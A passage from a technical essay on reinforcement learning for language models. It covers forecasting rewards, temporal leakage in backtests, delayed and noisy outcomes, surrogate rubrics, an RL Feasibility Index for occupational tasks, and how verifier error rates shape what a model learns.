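2. A second language model, which could read later articles, decided whether each event had happened. It never saw the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues threw out questions that it couldn't settle with high confidence.
3. The model being trained read the earlier articles and produced four forecasts per question.
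4. Each forecast earned the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% earns −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.
5. The update made forecasts that beat their group's average more likely.

Training used 5,120 questions with forecast dates up to the end of January 2025, all about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Both tests used later dates, one with 500 questions made by the same procedure and the other with 293 questions written by people on the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts' confidence and how often the events happened.

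| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.23 | 0.248 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |

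The untrained model was hardly better than always answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, so part of the gain may come from its weak starting point. But the trained model also beat an untrained one with seven times as many parameters, on questions that people had written independently.

Discarding doubtful questions could have biased the training set. Events that happen usually produce an article, but those that don't may produce none, so "yes" may have been easier for the second model to confirm. Turtel and colleagues don't report what share of questions they discarded. Paleka and colleagues note a related bias in questions that developers generate from news reports after the fact, because the news mostly covers things that happened. *Curating the Future*, which also trained models on questions made from daily news, reports that performance dropped when it used the questions directly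 and improved only after careful selection.

Training on the past also allows a developer to use each event several times. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a model search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates before it settled, then scored every forecast against the one outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (These scores sum squared errors over several possible outcomes, so they aren't comparable with the ones above.) Training on several dates consistently beat training on one. The extra tasks are less useful than new events would be, because an upset makes all the forecasts of that event do badly together.

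### How later information leaks in

A test on past events measures forecasting only if the model has no access to information from after the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 settled Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff. For 41% and 55%, respectively, at least one page revealed the answer. Some sites had updated old pages, and others displayed new headlines next to old articles. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles appeared beside a link to a story about a launch in December 2023.

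El Lahib and colleagues had a language model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with strong leaks. The same model had graded the pages for leaks, and its grades matched human grades on 76% of a sample, so the leak rates are approximate.

*ForecastGym* (2026) also found leaks with every search provider it tested. One provider's filter removed results dated after the cutoff but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. With that filter, a Gemini model had a Brier score of 0.080, far better than prediction markets achieve on current questions. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), scores fell by 25 to 37 points when the test blocked later web pages.

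Filtering out individual pages doesn't fully solve the problem, because search engines rank old pages using current knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. *FutureSim* (2026) therefore replaces live search with a folder of articles, to which the software adds one day's news at a time. Its search tool relies on a language model whose training ended before the events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses monthly snapshots of the news. Turtel and colleagues rely on the publishers' own dates and drop articles that lack a clear one. This protects less well if a publisher has edited an article without changing its date. El Lahib and colleagues, for example, found a page supposedly last updated in 2020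 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

Leaks matter more in training than in testing. A leak in testing only inflates the score, but a leak in training rewards the model for finding the page with the answer, which doesn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet. Even without a search tool, one question can reveal information about the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on who won an election has learned something about who won the earlier primary.

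The model's memory is a third source of leaks, because its training text may describe the outcome. Developers usually check for this by comparing scores on events before and after the model's training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only events from at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, which the models can't have memorized. Four of the five still did better on the older events, as a model with leaks would. Models know more about the period around their cutoff, so they can do better on older events without having memorized the answers. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate this knowledge from memorized answers. Developers also need outside information, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff or a comparison with a model that can't have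 seen the outcomes.

A partial memory of the outcome improves a forecast's score more than proportionally. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the true outcome, the Brier score falls by the fraction $w(2-w)$. For an event that happened, a forecast of 40% made without the leak scores 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score by three-quarters, to 0.09.

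### Waiting a day

The other approach is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this every day. It draws on 72 websites to generate about 2,000 questions and keeps 500 that should settle the next day. At 20:00 an agent searches the web and gives a probability for each question, and the software stores everything the agent did. At 20:30 the next evening the system looks up the outcomes, computes each reward as the negative Brier score and updates the model.

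Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. On a separate set of questions in several formats, all three models did better after training, and some beat a GPT-5.4 model with web search on some days. The system avoids the worst leaks because the answers don't exist yet when the models search. But the models can look up prediction market odds, so they may have partly learned to copy those odds.

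Han and colleagues chose questions due to settle within a day, but over five days of observation an average of 35.65% had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Some events had been postponed or cancelled, and some websites were slow to publish results. The resolution curve $F$ was therefore 0.64 at one day, instead of the planned 1.

The system discards questions whose answers haven't arrived. With 500 questions a day and four forecasts for each, that wastes about 710 agent runs a day, so each usable question takes about 1.55 times as many runs as it would if every answer arrived. Han and colleagues concede that some of the answers would have become available later. In their separate daily test, they look up outcomes a day later so that more questions can be resolved.

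Discarding may also bias the labels. Suppose 30% of the retrieved answers are "yes". If every missing answer is "no", the true rate is $0.30 \times 0.6435$, or 19%. If every missing answer is "yes", it is 55%. Both extremes are unlikely, but only the missing answers could narrow the range. A developer can look up a random sample of them a week later. If the sample has the same share of "yes" answers as the retrieved ones, discarding the rest costs money but doesn't change what the model learns.

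Medical records have a similar problem, because a hospital's record usually stops when the patient leaves. Lightning Rod, the company behind Future-as-Label, says it used the method to train a 120-billion-parameter model on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, with events from later in each patient's record as the outcomes. It says calibration error fell by about 70%. When a record ends early, a developer who assumes nothing further happened will count complications at home as good outcomes. If the developer instead drops patients with short records, the remaining patients are probably sicker than average.

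### What delayed and noisy outcomes cost in theory

Online learning theory studies a learner that makes a choice in each round and then receives feedback. The learner's regret is the total score it loses compared with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. With immediate feedback, good algorithms keep the regret over $T$ rounds to roughly $\sqrt{T}$. If each result instead arrives $D$ rounds late and the world is stable, the learner mostly starts learning later, which adds at most roughly $D$ to the regret.

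In the worst case the delay multiplies the regret. One solution is to run $D+1$ separate learners in rotation, so that each receives its last result before its next turn. Each learner then faces $T/(D+1)$ rounds, and together their regret is

$$(D+1)\sqrt{\frac{T}{D+1}} = \sqrt{(D+1)\,T}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds, regret is about 100 without delay. With a delay of 99 rounds, it rises to about 200 in a stable world and 1,000 in the worst case, where the world changes in the way that is hardest for the algorithm and no algorithm can do much better. Delay is therefore a much smaller problem on tasks where past lessons still apply.

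These results assume that every answer eventually arrives. If the "no" answers never do, the learner converges on the wrong base rate, however long it runs. The simple theory also leaves out the fact that, in language-model training, a stored forecast comes from an earlier version of the model. After a day the earlier and current versions are nearly the same, but after six months of updates, a rule that assumes the current model made the forecast may no longer be accurate.

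Outcomes are also noisy, even when they are recorded perfectly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one model forecasts 70% while another forecasts 60%. The 70% forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.07 lower if the event happens and 0.13 higher if it doesn't. On average it is only 0.01 lower, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.09 across events. It would take about 340 independent events of this kind before the better model's average lead was twice its standard error. Events in the same month often depend on the same few developments, so the real number would be higher.

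The update rule can make this noise harmful. Many versions of group-based training divide each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. Ye and colleagues show that this shifts the forecast that training aims for whenever the spread depends on the outcome. If forecasts scored with the Brier score cluster around a correct 30%, the spread is about 2.3 times as large when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread reduces the influence of cases where the event happens, and their formula puts the target at about 15%. Once the forecasts reach 15%, the target drops to about 7%, so training pushes the model towards false certainty. In their experiments, dividing by the spread made probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. Subtracting the group's average, as Turtel and colleagues do, doesn't cause this problem.

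### Substitutes for waiting

A developer can sometimes reward forecasts using a signal that is available sooner than the outcome. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, produce a daily price that serves as a rough probability. If the market price is 70% in the example above, the reward favours the 70% forecast over the 60% one on every question, so the 340 events aren't needed. But if the price is 65%, the two forecasts earn the same reward, and more questions won't help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes this as trading variance for bias, since prices can reflect thin trading, herding or mistakes.

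*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that models learned better from the prices of busy markets than from final outcomes, and attributes the weak results of earlier projects to noise in the outcomes. But noise can't be a decisive obstacle, because *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes matched or beat the much more advanced o1, and Turtel and colleagues' model beat a larger related model. Markets also exist only for questions that interest traders, and a model trained to match market prices may never learn to outperform them.

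Medical researchers have long used such substitutes, which they call surrogate endpoints. A trial may measure blood pressure or tumour size because deaths take years to accumulate. A surrogate is valid only if it predicts the outcome and the treatment affects the outcome through it, so that an improvement in the surrogate brings the expected improvement in the outcome.

Suppose half of a group of patients have irregular heartbeats, and 10% of these die within a year, against 4% of the rest. The overall death rate is 7%. We would expect a drug that stops every irregular heartbeat to lower it to 4%. But if the drug also raises everyone's risk by five percentage points by some other route, the death rate rises to 9%, even though irregular heartbeats, the surrogate, have been eliminated. Something similar happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s. Doctors had prescribed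 certain drugs after heart attacks because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, but in the trial these drugs led to more deaths than a placebo.

In forecasting, a rubric can reward good reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. Chai and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way. The model divided its research into segments, and a second language model scored each segment on its search, use of evidence, inference, probability estimates and record-keeping.

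They also worked out when such a score can replace the outcome. Let $V_k$ be the expected final reward given everything known before segment $k$. The ideal score for the segment is

$$r_k^* = V_{k+1} - V_k.$$

If a search raises the expected reward from −0.20 to −0.12, it should earn 0.08. On average, such scores push each segment in the same direction as the true outcome would, but with less noise, because later luck doesn't affect them. An imperfect rubric still gives a better estimate if its error is smaller than the noise it removes. For example, if the standard deviation of the update is 5 with outcomes and 3 with ideal scores, the rubric's typical error has to be below 2.

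The rubric doesn't guarantee that higher-scoring reasoning leads to better forecasts. It adds up marks for good practice, so a well-documented search for irrelevant facts could score well. Chai and colleagues' own data cast some doubt on the connection. In 150 attempts at 30 questions, forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as forecasts without any. They see this as evidence that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning, but it is equally compatible with the errors making little difference to the forecast. In that case, a reward for avoiding errors would be a poor substitute for one based on outcomes. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

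The training results are more encouraging, but mixed. With the better of two training algorithms, the model's Brier score fell from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench and from 0.162 to 0.147 on Polymarket-Sim, where the market's own prices scored 0.134. When the model worked without dividing its research into segments, the same algorithm and rubric left the ForecastBench score almost unchanged (0.198 before and 0.197 after) and lowered accuracy on Polymarket-Sim from 70% to 65%. Chai and colleagues didn't compare against a model trained on the outcomes of the same questions, so their results don't show whether using the rubric is better than waiting for outcomes. The questions they wrote for training were due to settle within three to seven days, so waiting would have taken about a week.

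A developer can test a surrogate on items that do settle by checking whether changes to the model that raise the surrogate also improve the outcome. This check is needed because a surrogate can predict outcomes well across existing answers and still fail once training optimizes it. For items that never settle, the developer has to assume that the same relationship holds. That is a large assumption for the merger rumours, because the 20 that somebody confirmed or denied probably had better evidence behind them than the 80 that were never settled.

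## Combining the measures into a single score

A developer can compare a handful of tasks on rater agreement, the expert–novice gap, the cost ratio and the resolution delay separately, but a single score makes it easier to sort thousands. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) calculates such a score, the RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index, for work tasks across the US economy. The index rates how practical it would be to build an environment in which RL could improve a language model at a task. Ease of verification is one of its components.

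### How the index works

The tasks come from O\*NET, a US government database with 17,951 statements describing the tasks people do in 894 occupations. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reads each statement together with the job title and a rubric.

1. The model decides whether somebody could do the task mainly by digital means. If not, the task fails this "gate" and scores 0.
2. For the remaining tasks, the model names the main output and predicts which property will be the biggest obstacle to training.
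3. It scores eight dimensions from 1 to 10, where 10 is best for training, and justifies each score before giving it. The dimensions are the method of verification, how easily software can simulate the setting, how much of the relevant information is in digital form, how little the task varies, how few decisions follow one another, the feedback, access to tools, and whether the output is something a grader can inspect.
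4. A separate calculation takes the average of the eight scores, $\bar S$, and stretches it to a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\bar S - 1}{9}\times 100.$$

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. The job title matters because the same task description can refer to different work. For example, preparing reports means formatting tables of numbers for a statistical assistant, but weighing qualitative evidence for a chief sustainability officer.

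A task's verification score is 1 if judging it takes rare experts who disagree and the task leaves nothing to inspect, and 10 if a program can check it with certainty. This single scale combines rater agreement, the need for experts and the existence of an automatic check, although these can vary separately. A short story is hard to place on this scale because qualified readers are plentiful and the text is easy to inspect, but the readers disagree.

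A task scores 1 on feedback if information about performance is rare, arrives late and covers only the work as a whole. It scores 10 if the information is immediate and shows what is right or wrong in every step. The score therefore combines the resolution delay with the level of detail. An answer to the maths problem gets an instant verdict, but the verdict doesn't show which step went wrong.

The rubric also has the model consider methods that exist now or could plausibly exist within five years, including better AI judges. A high verification score may therefore reflect a prediction about future verifiers.

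Of the 17,893 tasks with valid scores, 43.9% failed the gate, and the rest averaged 52.0. Verification averaged 5.2, the second lowest of the eight dimensions after task variability at 4.4. In an earlier version of the index, scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash, data entry keyers ranked highest among occupations, at 71.0.

The eight scores mostly rise and fall together. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ran a principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from task to task. It explains 69.0% of the variation in all eight. Cronbach's α, which measures how closely a set of scores move together (and is different from Krippendorff's α), is 0.919. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of scores.

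The properties may actually occur together, since digital, rule-bound work tends to be easy both to simulate and to check. But the model also gives all eight scores in one response, so a favorable overall judgment of the task could raise every score. Requesting each score separately would help distinguish these explanations.

### Averaging a low verification score

A task that scores 9 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification averages 8, which gives it an index of 77.8. That is higher than the average for data entry keyers, and three-quarters of all tasks score 56.9 or less. But nobody can reliably tell good answers to this task from bad ones, so there would be little basis for rewarding a model in training.

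The rubric almost rules this case out, because a task that leaves nothing to inspect can't also score 9 for having an output that graders can inspect. A task that scores 3 on verification and 7 on everything else is more realistic, since a quarter of the tasks that pass the gate score 3 or less on verification. Such a task has an index of 61.1, well above the average of 52.0.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a perfectly verifiable task in a setting that software can't simulate is no easier to train than a perfectly simulable task that nobody can verify. That is a good reason to treat the two properties alike, but not to add their scores, because if either defect is enough to prevent training, a high score on one property can't make up for a low score on the other. They accept this reasoning for physical work, where they use a gate because good scores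 elsewhere wouldn't make training feasible.

Averaging tasks into occupations raises a similar problem. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) argues that linear exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another, because automating some tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable.

The developer could instead multiply the scores, so that a single score near zero lowers the product sharply. But the result depends on where the scale starts. If the developer first converts the scores to run from 0 to 1, the task with seven 9s gets a product of 0, because its 1 for verification becomes 0. On the original scale from 1 to 10, the geometric mean (the eighth root of the product) is 6.84, which converts to 64.9 out of 100. Multiplication makes sense only if zero means a property is entirely absent, and the lowest grade in a rubric rarely means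 that.

Using the lowest of the eight scores as the result avoids this problem but magnifies noise. If a task's true score is 6 on every dimension and the model returns 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability, the average stays close to 6, with a standard deviation of 0.29, but the lowest score is 5 in 96% of cases.

### Three rules applied to the five tasks

The table uses illustrative ratings that a developer might give the five running tasks on each measure, from 0 to 1, where 1 is best for training.

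| Task | Raters agree | Novices match experts | Checks are cheap | Truth arrives soon | Mean | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| Code | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.576 | 0.8 |
| Medical answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.072 | 0.4 |
| Forecast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.1 |
| Short story | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.065 | 0.2 |

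Every rule ranks the maths problem first and the code second, but each orders the other three tasks differently. The mean puts the forecast third and the medical answer last, while the lowest score reverses the two. The rankings therefore differ on exactly the tasks where a developer needs guidance. The product also puts the forecast third, but that ranking is fragile, since lowering the forecast's speed rating from 0.10 to 0.05 moves it to last place.

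The most useful order depends on the developer's plans. A developer who needs a better model next month can't use a forecast about next year, so the lowest score is the right guide. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, avoids the wait and makes the forecast much more like the maths problem. It doesn't help with the story, because readers would still disagree. All three rules score a defect that a developer can fix the same as one that nobody can.

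### Agreement between scoring models

The ratings that go into a composite can also be wrong. To check them, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ran the same rubric with two more language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Ratings from any two of the three models had a correlation of about 0.97 across occupations and between 0.87 and 0.90 across individual tasks.

Much of this agreement is about which work is physical. Gemini and GPT made the same gate decision on 95.3% of tasks. Even if their scores for the tasks that passed had been unrelated, that level of gate agreement would have produced a correlation of about 0.74 across tasks. The correlation was 0.90, so their scores for digital work were also substantially similar. Averaging about 20 tasks per occupation then cancels many of the remaining differences.

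A correlation doesn't measure differences in average score. GLM gave the tasks that passed its gate an average of 59.6, compared with 52.0 for Gemini. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a developer who trained on every digital task that scored above 60 would choose about a third of them using Gemini's scores and half using GLM's.

Models agreed far less in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026), which tested the dominant rubric for scoring jobs' exposure to AI by giving three leading models identical tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%. In an analysis of US counties, the estimated effect of AI changed from significantly negative to insignificantly positive depending on which model did the scoring.

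The RL Feasibility Index seems more stable, since its average across occupations ranged only from 29.0 to 33.1 between models. But 57% agreement and a correlation of 0.97 are different statistics, so comparing them directly makes the gap between the two rubrics look larger than it is.

Agreement also does not show that the models are right, since they could share a mistake. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes a deeper objection from Yin and colleagues, who call the approach "circular" because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument.

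An average can also look more reliable than its verification component. In the supplement to *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures*, a language model scores tasks on five dimensions. One is judgement, on which tasks with clear, verifiable success criteria score highest. When the researchers reworded the prompt and rescored 100 tasks, the intraclass correlation between the old and new averages was 0.918, but for judgement alone it was 0.546, the lowest of the five.

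Judgement also formed a separate factor in that analysis, and across occupations it correlated negatively with the other dimensions. Roofers, for example, do work with fairly clear success criteria and almost no digital content. The researchers therefore kept judgement as a separate axis. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's gate removes most work like roofing before scoring, which hides this conflict.

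### Comparing the index with outcomes

The index also correlates at 0.912 across occupations with an established measure of AI exposure, published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2024. That measure is based on whether a language model, with or without extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation drops to 0.379, and it is −0.102 with a version of the measure labelled by people. Most of the overall match came from both measures giving physical work low scores.

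For digital work, the two measures differ most on research, engineering and writing jobs, which score high on exposure and low on RL feasibility. This difference may be correct, because a model can speed up writing that nobody can grade reliably. But it means that agreement with the older measure provides little evidence for the index on the tasks where verification matters most.

An earlier version of the paper also compared the index with job openings. After the release of ChatGPT, openings fell by a further 2.9% for each standard deviation higher an occupation scored, but this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.085). Openings depend on wages, adoption and many other factors, so even a clear result would have been weak evidence about training.

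Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call validation against observed adoption a natural next step, and data for this are becoming available. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey to measure AI adoption for individual tasks, and found that exposure scores explain some of that adoption. But people use AI for plenty of work that nobody can verify, so adoption is also an indirect test.

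The best test of the index would be to train a model on tasks from across the scale and see whether it improves more on the high-scoring ones. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compare their index with other exposure measures, pay, seniority and job openings, but not with gains from training. A cheaper test could use data like those in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which tracks AI success rates on thousands of work tasks as judged by workers. If the index is useful, success rates should have risen faster on high-scoring tasks, though models also improve for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning.

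The full experiment would be expensive because a developer would need about 85 kinds of task, each with its own training run, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between score and gain. Measuring the gains precisely is also hard. Wang and Qi found that four runs on the same airline task usually had the same result, so repeating tasks added little information. With 20 test tasks, the uncertainty on each candidate's pass rate was about ±0.24.

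An index that describes only the task also leaves out the effect of the model's current ability. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) reports that developers routinely discard tasks that a model always passes or always fails. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only 8% do, so the model would have far less to learn from the second task even if both had the same index score.

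### Novelty and verifiability

Some researchers keep two numbers separate instead of merging eight. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, pairs verifiability with novelty, the share of a task's decisions on which an AI system can't predict what the person wants. Verifiability here means how well a program can check the output. Liang models the human effort that each decision requires as

$$h = \nu(1-0.8v) + 0.05(1-v) + 0.02,$$

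where $\nu$ is novelty and $v$ is verifiability, both between 0 and 1. The first term is the effort of specifying what the person wants, which the system can reduce by up to 80% if it can check and correct its own work. The second is the effort of human checking, and the 0.02 is a fixed cost of coordination.

The table applies the formula to Liang's four types of task, with 0.1 as a low value and 0.8 or 0.9 as a high one. In the last column, human checking costs ten times as much.

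| Task | Novelty | Verifiability | Effort | Effort with costlier checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine bug fix | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New algorithm with tests | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Standard report | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Frontier research | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.21 |

An average of verifiability and familiarity ($1-\nu$) would be 0.55 for the algorithm and 0.50 for the report, which would hide the different work they need from people. The algorithm mainly needs someone to explain what they want, while the report needs someone to read it. The algorithm takes more effort under Liang's constants, but the report takes more if human checking requires ten times as much effort. Liang chose the constants rather than measuring them, and says that the simulations don't prove the model.

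This scheme doesn't fully solve the problem of combining measures, because its verifiability score still merges several of them. Liang also deliberately leaves out delay, such as the years a clinical trial takes.

Catalini and colleagues use the cost of automating a task and the cost of checking it as their two axes. Work that is cheap to automate falls in the "Safe Industrial Zone" if people can afford to check it and in the "Runaway Risk Zone" if they can't. Both axes are costs, so price data could show that a task is in the wrong zone, which makes its placement much easier to dispute than a rubric score of 6.

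### A profile of separate measures

A developer can also report each measure in its own units, with a range. LISER's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* recommends reporting exposure scores as ranges rather than single figures, after estimates of the share of highly exposed occupations ran from 14% to 51% depending on the model.

Suppose two experts judge 100 answers for each of the five tasks, using an answer key or tests where these exist. The agreement ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for samples of that size, and the other entries are illustrative.

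| Task | Two experts agree | Expert–novice gap | Cost of one check | Wait for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 100% (96–100%) | 0 (0–0.02) | Under $0.01 | Seconds |
| Code | 95% (89–98%) | 0.05 (0.01–0.10) | $0.10–$12.50 | Minutes |
| Medical answer | 80% (71–87%) | 0.15 (0.08–0.22) | $5–$20 | Days |
| Forecast | 98% (93–99%) | 0.01 (0–0.03) | Under $0.10 | Up to two years |
| Short story | 58% (48–67%) | 0.02 (0–0.06) | $1.25–$5 | Days |

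The low end of the cost range for code assumes that a $100 test suite checks a thousand answers, and the high end assumes that it checks eight. The agreement ranges for code and the forecast overlap, so 100 answers aren't enough to show whether experts agree more on code or on the forecast. The agreement ranges for the medical answer and the story don't overlap.

The developer can then apply limits that suit the project. With a month and at most $5 per check, the medical answer is probably too expensive and the forecast too slow. With two years and a larger budget, both become usable. The story is affordable in either case, but the experts agree on it only slightly more often than they would by chance. The developer can change these limits without measuring anything again, whereas a composite score has the developer's priorities built into it.

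The drawback is the cost of measuring. At $10 a verdict, having two experts judge 100 medical answers costs $2,000. Doing the same for all 10,045 O\*NET tasks that passed Gemini's gate would cost about $20 million. A language model can score them for a tiny fraction of that, so a cheap index makes sense as a first filter, provided that the developer sets a separate minimum for verification and then measures the tasks that pass. A random sample of the rejected tasks is also worth measuring, since tasks rejected by mistake would otherwise go unnoticed.

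## How errors in a checker change what a model learns

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs still has to work out what those errors will do to training. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. With $r$ for the true reward, which is 1 or 0, both cases fit one formula:

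$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid r] = a + (1-a-b)\,r.$$

Training algorithms usually compare attempts at the same prompt. Every attempt's expected reward includes the same $a$, which cancels in the comparison. The average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to $J = 1-a-b$. The table shows the effect on a group of eight attempts, two of which are right.

| | Perfect verifier | $a=0.2$, $b=0.1$ | $a=0.5$, $b=0.5$ | $a=0.6$, $b=0.5$ |
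|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Expected reward, right answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward, wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Right answer against the group average | +0.75 | +0.525 | 0 | −0.075 |
| Wrong answer against the group average | −0.25 | −0.175 | 0 | +0.025 |

When J is 0.7, the average update points in the right direction at 70% of its full strength. When J is 0, the average update doesn't push the model toward right or wrong answers, and when J is below 0, it pushes the model toward wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a J of 0, even though most of its verdicts are correct when most of the answers are right.

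For algorithms that also divide by the spread of rewards in each group, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that the average gap between right and wrong answers becomes $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards. In the example, a J of 0.7 lowers that gap from 2.31 to 1.45, about 63% of its original size.

### Estimating J from agreement

Measuring $a$ and $b$ requires a trusted reference. Without one, a developer can sometimes work J out from how often raters agree. Suppose every answer is truly right or wrong, and each rater gives the wrong verdict with probability $\rho$, independently of the other raters and equally often on right and wrong answers. Then $a=b=\rho$ and $J = 1-2\rho$. As in the estimates of label noise, two such raters agree with probability $A = (1-\rho)^2+\rho^2$, which rearranges to

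$$J = \sqrt{2A-1}.$$

Raters who agree on 73% of answers would have an error rate of 16% and a J of about 0.68. J would be about 0.45 at 60% agreement and 0.95 at 95% agreement.

The formula still returns a number when its assumptions are false. It would give a J of 0.4 for two experts who agree on 58% of short stories, although there is no true verdict on a short story. If raters err in one direction only, the result depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose raters accept every right answer and 40% of wrong ones, so their actual J is 0.6. When 90% of the answers are right, two raters agree on 95% of them and the formula gives 0.95. When only 20% are right, they agree on 62% and it gives 0.48.

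Shared mistakes are the most harmful. The novices with a misconception about medical advice agree with one another on 90.5% of items, so the formula gives a J of 0.90. But they are right on only 68% of items, so their actual J is 0.36 if their errors fall equally on safe and unsafe advice. The careless novices are also right on 68% of items, but they agree on only 56.5%, and the formula correctly gives 0.36.

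The correct J averages 0.36 for both groups, but it varies across items only for the misled novices. The careless novices have a J of 0.36 on every item, while the misled novices have 0.90 on the 70% of items they understand and −0.90 on the rest. Training on the careless novices' verdicts therefore pushes a model weakly towards the truth on every item, whereas training on the misled novices' verdicts pushes it strongly towards the truth on most items and equally strongly towards the misconception on the others.

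### Random errors

Rad and colleagues modelled training on one prompt as a contest between right and wrong answers. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers wrongly and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether $p$ rises or falls. Any J above 0 eventually drives $p$ to 0, though a smaller J takes longer. By their estimate, training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps.

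They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly altering the test suites' verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of separate validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
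| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order matches the theory, and so does the collapse when J turns negative. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained with noise eventually performs as well as one trained without it, because the noisy runs were still behind when it stopped. Rad and colleagues also show that the prediction changes if the developer adds the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty and the reward then balance at a point that depends on J, so a noisier verifier leads to a worse model however long training lasts.

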